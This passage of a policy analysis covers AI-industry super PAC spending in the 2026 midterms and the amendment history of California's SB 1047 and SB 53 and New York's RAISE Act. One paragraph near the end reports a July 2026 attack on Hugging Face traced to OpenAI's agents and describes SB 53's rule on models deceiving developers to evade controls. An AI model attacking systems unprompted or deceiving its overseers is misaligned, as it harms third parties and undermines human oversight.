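Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. Fortune (2025) reported that the group hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. The two groups share a strategist. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes the Fairshake model as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

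The Leading the Future network's main aim is a single federal AI standard that overrides stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on FEC filings. These donations account for $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised.

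The network itself gave a larger figure, announcing in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that the main super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025, and Axios reports another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. By October 14 the super PAC's total was just under $76 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, so it raised less than $1 million after March. The $140 million probably included pledges and money for the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors.

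Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. It supports binding safety rules for frontier developers and opposes overriding state laws unless there are adequate federal ones. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the group's nonprofit, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the first donation, the company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent vast sums to oppose regulation (quoted in WYSU, 2026).

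Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not use its gift to influence federal elections, a condition discussed in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the nonprofit gave at least $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its network's Democratic arm. It could do this with other donors' money, since it said in June that it had raised $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But if Anthropic's gift pays for the nonprofit's staff and issue advertising, more of the other donors' money is available for elections, so the gift could still increase election spending indirectly.

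The company's employees could give to the super PACs directly. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million from employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

| Group | Main funders | Aim | Party arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | One light federal standard | Think Big (Democratic), American Mission (Republican) |
| Public First | Anthropic, its employees and undisclosed donors | Binding rules for frontier developers | Jobs and Democracy (Democratic), Defending Our Values (Republican) |
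| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and teachers' unions | To make AI money a liability for candidates | None |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | To make Democrats the party that opposes AI companies | None |

The last two groups belong to the faction Gage calls AI Populists. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. These two groups mostly attacked candidates, while the two large networks mostly supported candidates.

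Disclosure is incomplete on both sides. Public First doesn't have to say who gave most of its nonprofit's money. Leading the Future names its largest donors but not the firms that make its advertisements. In May, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced a complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding those firms behind shell companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that each group had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations that registered on the same day.

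### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had written New York's law on frontier AI, entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district in October 2025. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the winner of the primary was almost certain to replace him because the Manhattan district is strongly Democratic. Bores was an obvious target for a group that wanted to discourage other legislators from writing similar laws.

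One early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future spent $8.16 million attacking him through its Democratic arm, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him. Four Anthropic employees, including Jan Leike, gave the Public First network about $2.1 million between June 8 and June 11, less than three weeks before the vote.

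Sledge gives a total of $21.3 million for the race, while Transformer's figures add up to $23.2 million. Most of the difference is in Public First's spending, which Citation Needed puts at $13.2 million. By either count, the two networks spent more on this seat than on any other.

On June 23 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman and former Nadler aide. Leading the Future's main target had lost, but it is doubtful that the group's money was the reason, since Bores had nearly twice as much AI money on his side as against him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so a voter who wanted strict rules could have chosen either man. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Democrats in Manhattan want AI regulated.

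Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores has reason to say that because he lost, but several donors reacted as if he were right. Public First Action attributed its surge in donations to a backlash against attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, announced in October that he would not give again.

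Leading the Future's main super PAC still held $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But the group never attacked another candidate on a similar scale. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and the campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

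In November the Democratic National Committee adopted a related rule for its 2028 presidential debates. According to Libnanews, candidates will have to denounce certain advertisements that super PACs and nonprofits run for them or against their rivals.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from about $50 million to well over $100 million, mostly because sources count different things.

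| Total | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Late October | Primary spending by the two large networks | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | November 6 | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs | Gage, from Transformer's tracker |
| $79 million | November 5 | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, from Citation Needed's tracker |
| At least $117 million | After the election | $54 million by Leading the Future and $63 million by Public First | NDTV Profit |

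Sledge's figure leaves out the general election and smaller groups such as Guardrails Alliance. The large networks spent most of their money early, which reduces the effect of these omissions. Citation Needed's *Networks* put Public First's spending at $20.8 million by July 9, and the total had reached only $23.3 million by October 22.

The next two figures should be closer, since both rely on FEC filings. Transformer's tracker covers a selected list of committees, according to *About This Tracker*, so the two figures may cover different committees. The larger problem is that Gage, using that tracker, gives $27.9 million for all the groups favouring lighter rules, while Citation Needed counted $37.3 million for Leading the Future alone by November 22. The lower figure might omit the $8.2 million spent against Bores or the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent in the general election.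 Either omission would explain most of the gap. Replacing $27.9 million with $37.3 million raises Gage's total to about $82 million, close to Stan's.

The Bloomberg figures in NDTV Profit seem to cover more than independent expenditures in federal races. Public First supplied its own figure of $63 million, about $40 million more than Citation Needed found in its filings. A nonprofit can spend heavily on issue advertising and organising that doesn't appear in those filings. Anthropic's two gifts also totalled $40 million, though this may be a coincidence. For Leading the Future, the difference may include spending on state races, such as over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect.

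Transfers are another possible source of error. By October 14, Leading the Future's main super PAC had paid out $52.2 million, but $47 million of this went to other committees, so adding those payments to what its arms spent on candidates counts the same money twice. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) gives a larger sum, more than $237 million by June, but that is the amount raised by 17 technology PACs.

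The post-election reports due on December 3 cover October 15 to November 23. They show late donations, overhead and remaining cash, but should change the candidate totals very little, because super PACs must report large independent expenditures within 48 hours, or 24 hours close to an election. Transformer's December 1 total for Think Big was $18.79 million, within 2 percent of Citation Needed's November 22 figure.

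A reasonable estimate is therefore that AI groups spent about $80 million for and against federal candidates. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counts $3.2 billion in outside spending in decided general-election races and $777 million in primaries, which makes the AI groups' share about 2 percent. MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, reported spending $471 million this year in its post-election filing (*FEC Form 3X*, 2026). Brockman gave MAGA Inc. $25 million (Singh, *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*, 2026), the same amount he and his wife gave to Leading the Future. The gift to MAGA Inc. may have done more for his access to the White House than the gift to Leading the Future.

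### Win rates and contested races

According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won (85 percent), with two races still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won (59 percent). The difference mainly reflects how safe the candidates' seats were, so it is weak evidence that the campaign for lighter rules was more successful.

A group that gives money to 45 candidates who each already have a 95 percent chance of winning can expect about 43 winners, even if its advertisements persuade nobody. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which improves a group's record and earns or rewards the loyalty of future members of Congress.

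Leading the Future began using the strategy in the year's first primaries. Its Republican arm spent $747,550 supporting Chris Gober and $511,025 supporting Jessica Steinmann, both Texans. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that both won more than half the vote in crowded fields, so neither race was close.

The win rates also omit the network's most famous success, Bores's defeat, because its figures cover only candidates it supported. Public First's seven losers presumably include him. More than half of Public First's reported spending was on Bores, so its record looks much worse when weighted by money.

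A fairer comparison uses only competitive general-election races. Gage, White and Stan identify a dozen candidates in such races whom one of the networks had helped in either a primary or the general election.

| Candidate | Party | Race | Network that helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Moskowitz | Democratic | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | Won |
| Darline Graham | Republican | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Lost |
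| Aaron Flint | Republican | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout | Republican | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel | Democratic | Colorado 8th | Public First | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democratic | Ohio 7th | Public First | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democratic | Pennsylvania 7th | Public First | Won |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska Senate | Public First | Won |
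| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25th | Public First | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2nd | Public First | Lost |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35th | Public First | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas 9th | Public First | Lost |

By this count, Leading the Future won one of four races and Public First won four of eight, which reverses their ranking. But party explains nearly all of the results. All four Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which network had helped them. Public First did better mainly because more of its candidates in close races were Democrats.

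The race in Florida's 25th district came closest to a direct contest between Leading the Future and Public First. Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future helped, beat Singer, whom Public First had helped. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI safety, Singer should have won. But Public First probably spent its money to help Singer win the Republican primary, since it also paid for attacks on one of his rivals there.

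Several other entries are just as imprecise. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout in her primary, which she won, and Public First also helped Marques and Ricketts in their primaries. Some press accounts wrongly describe this as general-election spending. Only Graham received a very large sum, about $5 million according to Citation Needed, in a normally safe Republican state.

The Republicans backed by the AI networks lost, but Republican groups with no special interest in AI did just as badly. PaidForPolitics finds that only 3 percent of the general-election money from the main Republican super PAC for Senate races supported a winner, and only 4 percent of the money from its House counterpart did. For the equivalent Democratic groups, the shares were 100 and 91 percent.

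The same problem affects the record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, whose 11 general-election targets all lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were 10 people, nine of them Republicans. Gage, who is sympathetic to the populists, warns that the effects of their money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A Democratic wave can't easily explain his defeat, which makes it the most interesting result for the populists. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But incumbents lose for many reasons, and one race can't show which reason mattered.

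Even a close contest between the networks would have revealed little about voters' views on AI, because many of the advertisements never mentioned it. The Texas Tribune (2026) found this in advertisements for congressional candidates in Texas. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future's network ran one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another calling Gober a "MAGA warrior".

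Campaign money can still get donors a hearing, but it didn't reliably make candidates agree with them. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after accepting Leading the Future's help, and McAdams called for federal guardrails.

### What voters told the exit polls

In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their choice for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Most news reports used the combined figure of 56 percent, while about 90 percent of voters called corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors.

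The NBC question combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters were thinking of the technology itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes its result as being about "AI data centers", which more than half of voters called a major factor. The television networks have shared one exit poll in past elections, so the CBS and NBC figures may come from the same interviews. If so, they don't confirm each other, and CBS's description suggests that many respondents were thinking of the data centres.

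Polls also differ on how many Americans expect AI to do more harm than good. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would harm society more than help it. CBS says only that "most voters" see more harm than good, which is consistent with two-thirds. Gallup's 2026 figure was much lower, 39 percent of adults. Much of the gap is probably due to wording, because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal harm and good, and many do. Gallup also surveyed all adults, including nonvoters. The exit poll therefore doesn't show that hostility rose from 39 to 67 percent within a year.

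CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centres in their communities. The poll can't show which view came first. Distrust of AI may turn people against data centres, or a dispute over a local data centre may be what first makes them distrust AI.

### The data centre measures

Local ballot measures provide clearer evidence because voters answered a specific question without a candidate or party attached. The Free Press Journal, citing Ballotpedia and CNBC, reports 41 measures in 10 states on restricting data centres. The industry lost all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota. Some banned construction, while others imposed a temporary halt, limited energy use, required a public vote before construction, or only advised officials to act.

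The counts differ here too. On election night, Stateline reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading and about a dozen were still uncounted, which implies a list of about 45. Bloomberg later wrote that 43 cities had voted for restrictions. The Free Press Journal puts 21 of the 41 measures in Ohio, while Gage says almost 20. These sources evidently used different lists at different stages of the count, but all show the industry losing nearly everywhere.

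Polls are a better guide to national opinion than data centre opponents' record of winning 40 of 41 ballot measures, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opposition is already organised. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

None of these measures would require a frontier developer to test a model or report an incident. If many places refused to allow data centres, computing power would become scarcer and AI development might slow, which some supporters of a pause would welcome. But analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. People who vote for higher electricity charges on data centres may also be happy for the same machines to run elsewhere.

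### Did AI decide the election?

The argument that AI swayed votes rests mainly on wins by candidates who attacked data centres. Democrats who took a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were "boosters" on its scale of AI policy views.

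Newsweek's comparison omits the most important figure, the share of boosters among Republicans who kept equally vulnerable seats. If 13 of every 15 Republicans in such seats were boosters, the losers were no more likely than the others to be boosters. Newsweek also made its count early, and Democrats eventually flipped more than 40 House seats.

The usual causes of a midterm defeat can account for most of the result. Since 1945 the president's party has gained House seats in only two midterms, in 1998 and 2002. In 2026 voters were also judging Trump's performance, high prices, accusations of corruption and the conflict with Iran. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but respondents ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The Democratic wave also reached places where AI groups spent almost nothing, including Kansas, where they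 spent $81,000 supporting the Republican senator who lost.

However, prices and data centres are difficult to separate. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, while AI groups spent about $80 million on candidates. Many of the advertisements against data centres linked the buildings to electricity bills, and linked tax breaks for their owners to corruption. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that voters had cared about "costs and corruption". Many voters probably saw data centres as an example of those complaints more than as a separate issue.

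CBS has the best evidence that opinions about data centres often didn't decide votes. Most self-identified Republicans opposed having a new one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. Researchers could estimate how many votes the issue moved by comparing the swing in districts where a company had proposed a data centre with the swing in similar districts where none had, allowing for advertising and past voting. To find out whether voters want tests or limits for frontier models, pollsters would need to ask a separate question that doesn't mention data centres.

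The midterms are therefore weak evidence of a mandate to control catastrophic AI risk. They are much better evidence that siding with AI companies on data centres had become risky, and that a large AI fund couldn't protect its candidates in a bad year for their party. Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate, despite more than $64 million in cryptocurrency money against him, cast further doubt on the Fairshake model.

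Politicians may still act as if they had a mandate. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California, will also enter Congress, although Wiener's San Francisco seat was never in doubt. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The group can achieve much of what its donors want by helping to keep 41 senators opposed, which takes far less public support than passing a law.

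## State AI safety bills: who asked for which changes

Most American rules for frontier models come from the states, whose bills are well documented. Legislatures publish a dated text each time they amend a bill, companies and advocates write letters about it, committee staff analyse it, and a governor who vetoes it gives reasons. Reading these documents in date order shows whose requests appear in the next version.

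This method can show that a change followed a request, but not that the request caused it. Several people may have asked for the same thing, or the bill's author may have planned it anyway. Private requests don't appear in the public record, and a cautious author may drop an idea before anyone objects to it. A match is stronger evidence when the request included an unusual detail, such as a particular number of days, or when the bill's author says where the change came from.

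### What SB 1047 would have required

California State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors, the outside groups that promoted it, were the Center for AI Safety's action fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost over $100 million. No model was known to be that large when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill that June.

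The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions the developer still controlled.

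Before releasing the model, the developer would have to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records of the tests. The developer could not release the model, or use it internally for most purposes, if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would also have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

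The attorney general could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for later violations. The legal standard was "reasonable care", which courts already use in injury cases. A court would consider how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' plans.

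### Anthropic's requests in 2024

Anthropic's letter of July 23 (Anthropic, 2024) is the most useful for this method because it listed the changes the company wanted section by section. Anthropic objected to the state enforcing detailed standards before any harm occurred, since nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans, be honest about them, and share the liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic promised its support only if the legislature made all the changes.

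Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that passed. Its sources are the bill and Nathan Calvin's list of the amendments, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin, now at Encode, then worked for the Center for AI Safety's action fund.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Met, though a supervisory board remained and grew from five members to nine |
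| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging reasonable care | Met |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Limit enforcement before harm has happened | Partly met: penalties mostly required harm or an imminent threat, but courts could still issue orders earlier |
| Exempt people who modify a model for less than $10 million, or 10 percent of its original cost if that is more | Mostly met, with a $10 million threshold |
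| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Not met |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours | Not met |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Not met, though their employers' duties became lighter |
| Delete a catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Not met |

There is good evidence in this case that the requests caused the changes. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes Wiener as saying that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. Besides Anthropic, small companies and developers of open models had complained about several of these provisions.

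The final version of the bill was stricter than the June version in at least one respect, because it moved the start of audits from 2028 to 2026. But it dropped the requirement that developers obtain an auditor's certificate before releasing a model, and developers didn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it wasn't certain. This wasn't an endorsement, but it was the most favorable response from any leading developer until Musk, who owns xAI, said a few days later that California should probably pass the bill.

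### Opponents and supporters

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated the same day as Anthropic's. It argued that the federal government was better equipped to handle national security risks such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It said states could deal with subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the company had not criticised a single provision. He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to the state's enforcement role but didn't propose different wording. Since no amendment could have satisfied OpenAI, its influence can't be measured by comparing drafts of the bill.

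Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta, which was giving away its Llama models, worried about liability for what other people did with them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it premature and asked Newsom to veto it. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had become more flexible but still saw "substantial problems".

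Among academics, Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU California and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported the bill. In September, over 100 Hollywood figures urged Newsom to sign it. Supporters like these mostly wanted the bill to become law and asked for few changes to the text, so their influence, like OpenAI's, is hard to see in the drafts.

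The amendments did not win over many legislators. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. The campaign against the bill had grown much larger even as the bill became milder.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

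Newsom's veto gave OpenAI the outcome it wanted, but he rejected its main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and disagreed with those who thought the state had no role in national security. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 doesn't mention the open-model developers' complaints, though he had said publicly earlier that month that the bill might have a chilling effect on them. A veto message, like any public statement, may leave out some of the reasons. The law he signed a year later casts doubt on the main reason he gave for the veto.

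### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend an approach to frontier models. Its three leaders were Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group's final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency and incident reporting.

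Wiener's second bill, SB 53, contained little more in early 2025 than whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how he expanded it in July, after the experts' report, to make large developers publish their safety plans. The legislature then cut it back.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the cuts were made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and made risk assessments confidential for models that a company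 uses only internally. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Threshold for catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
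| Published safety plan | Yes, and it had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes, but the company decides how strict it is |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No, though a company must say how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
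| Liability for failing to take reasonable care | Yes | No new liability |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Special state board | Yes | No |
| CalCompute | Yes, if the state funds it | Yes, if the state funds it |

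SB 53 kept the size threshold that Newsom had objected to in 2024 and added a revenue test, which narrows the law further to the largest companies. It also doesn't consider how a model is used, another of his objections. If those objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The duties and penalties changed most, so they were probably the real obstacle. But a crude threshold matters less when a company only has to publish documents, and Newsom had also received the experts' report before he signed SB 53.

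SB 53 made all four of the changes that Anthropic had requested without success in 2024. It dropped the cloud-customer checks, the protection for contractors and the catch-all category, and it set a 15-day deadline for most incident reports, the number Anthropic had proposed. This suggests that Anthropic influenced the bill, though Wiener's drafters could have taken the deadline from the European Union's AI Act, which also gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents.

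Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted in SB 53. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the last big round of cuts. In the same post, it asked for more detail about safety tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. The bill had just lost one such power, so some of the cuts seem to have gone further than Anthropic wanted. Industry groups are more likely to have asked for them. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill at the committee's hearing on September 11, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted more amendments. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text.

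OpenAI had asked Newsom that August to let companies meet California's requirements by following equivalent federal or European rules. SB 53 partly does this, since the state may accept compliance with suitable federal rules on reporting incidents. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed this move towards a national standard, and Meta called the law a positive step.

### What each side gained

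The companies fared much better than they would have under SB 1047. They avoided new liability for catastrophes, mandatory audits, a requirement to be able to shut down their models, and a ban on releasing dangerous ones. The maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the full requirements.

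The advocates also gained something compared with having no law. A large developer must now publish a safety plan and follow it, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 is stricter in one way than its predecessor, SB 1047, which mostly reserved penalties for violations that had caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for breaking these rules even if nobody has been harmed. Anthropic says that it and many other frontier companies already did most of what SB 53 requires, so the law's main effect may be to stop them from quietly dropping these practices when competition increases.

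The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the definition of an incident matters. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack by July 23, three days after tracing it to its own agents.

SB 53 requires developers to report most types of incident only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe happens. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Developers must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the attack qualified, since it happened during a test of hacking rather than of deception. If it did, OpenAI had until August 4 to report it, and the report would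 have been exempt from the state's public records law.

### New York, Illinois and two more California bills

The RAISE Act went through similar changes in New York. Bores wrote it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

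Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the bill. She signed it in December 2025 after its sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, agreed to amendments, which the legislature passed in 2026. The amendments brought the law much closer to SB 53. They removed the ban on release and set maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

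The lobbying may have caused these changes, but SB 53 is another possible explanation. Once California had a law that the leading companies accepted, Hochul could copy much of it and avoid a fight over whether New York's rules were too different. The companies' success in California therefore probably helped them in New York, whether or not they asked for the same changes there. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's law when Hochul signed it, but said they would prefer a federal one. Leading the Future was already campaigning against Bores by then.

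Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 includes the annual independent audits that California dropped the year before, so California's compromise hasn't stopped other states from going further.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, independent organisations approved by the state would certify AI models. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on their independence. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries and damage. A company might want certification mainly for that protection, and the bill's value to the public would depend on how demanding the certifiers were.

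### A Republican bill in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill with largely the same core requirements as SB 53. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the bill would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Fiefia withdrew it earlier this year and plans to bring it back in the coming session.

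The White House had told Utah's legislators in February that it opposed the bill. That is a likely reason for the withdrawal, though sponsors also withdraw bills because they lack votes or time. If the White House was the reason, its request to drop the bill succeeded without any change to the text, so a comparison of drafts would not show it.

Fiefia's case is some evidence that demand for these laws extends beyond Democratic states. He told a panel in Washington on December 1 that lawmakers from both parties were working together on AI safety, transparency and consumer protection. The next version of his bill may be stricter, because Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits. Fiefia said the difficulty was requiring audits without expanding government, and avoiding conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

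### Did the companies change their positions?

Anthropic's position has changed a lot, though in a direction it had predicted. In July 2024 the company said that the state should not decide what a safety plan contained. In a letter that August, it said that detailed rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew which practices worked. In November 2026, 27 months after that letter, Amodei proposed giving regulators the power to block a release or a training run. It is unclear whether the industry now knows which practices work.

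OpenAI's change is larger and harder to interpret. In 2024 it argued that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government. By 2026 it was backing state bills and calling for mandatory national rules. Its executives may have become more worried, or they may have decided that state laws were coming anyway and that it was better to help write them. OpenAI's response to a bill that required audits without giving it protection from lawsuits in return would help show which explanation is right.

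Meta opposed SB 1047 and later accepted SB 53, but SB 53 required so much less that this hardly counts as a change of mind. Andreessen Horowitz has continued to oppose state rules.

### Cost, open models and conflicting duties

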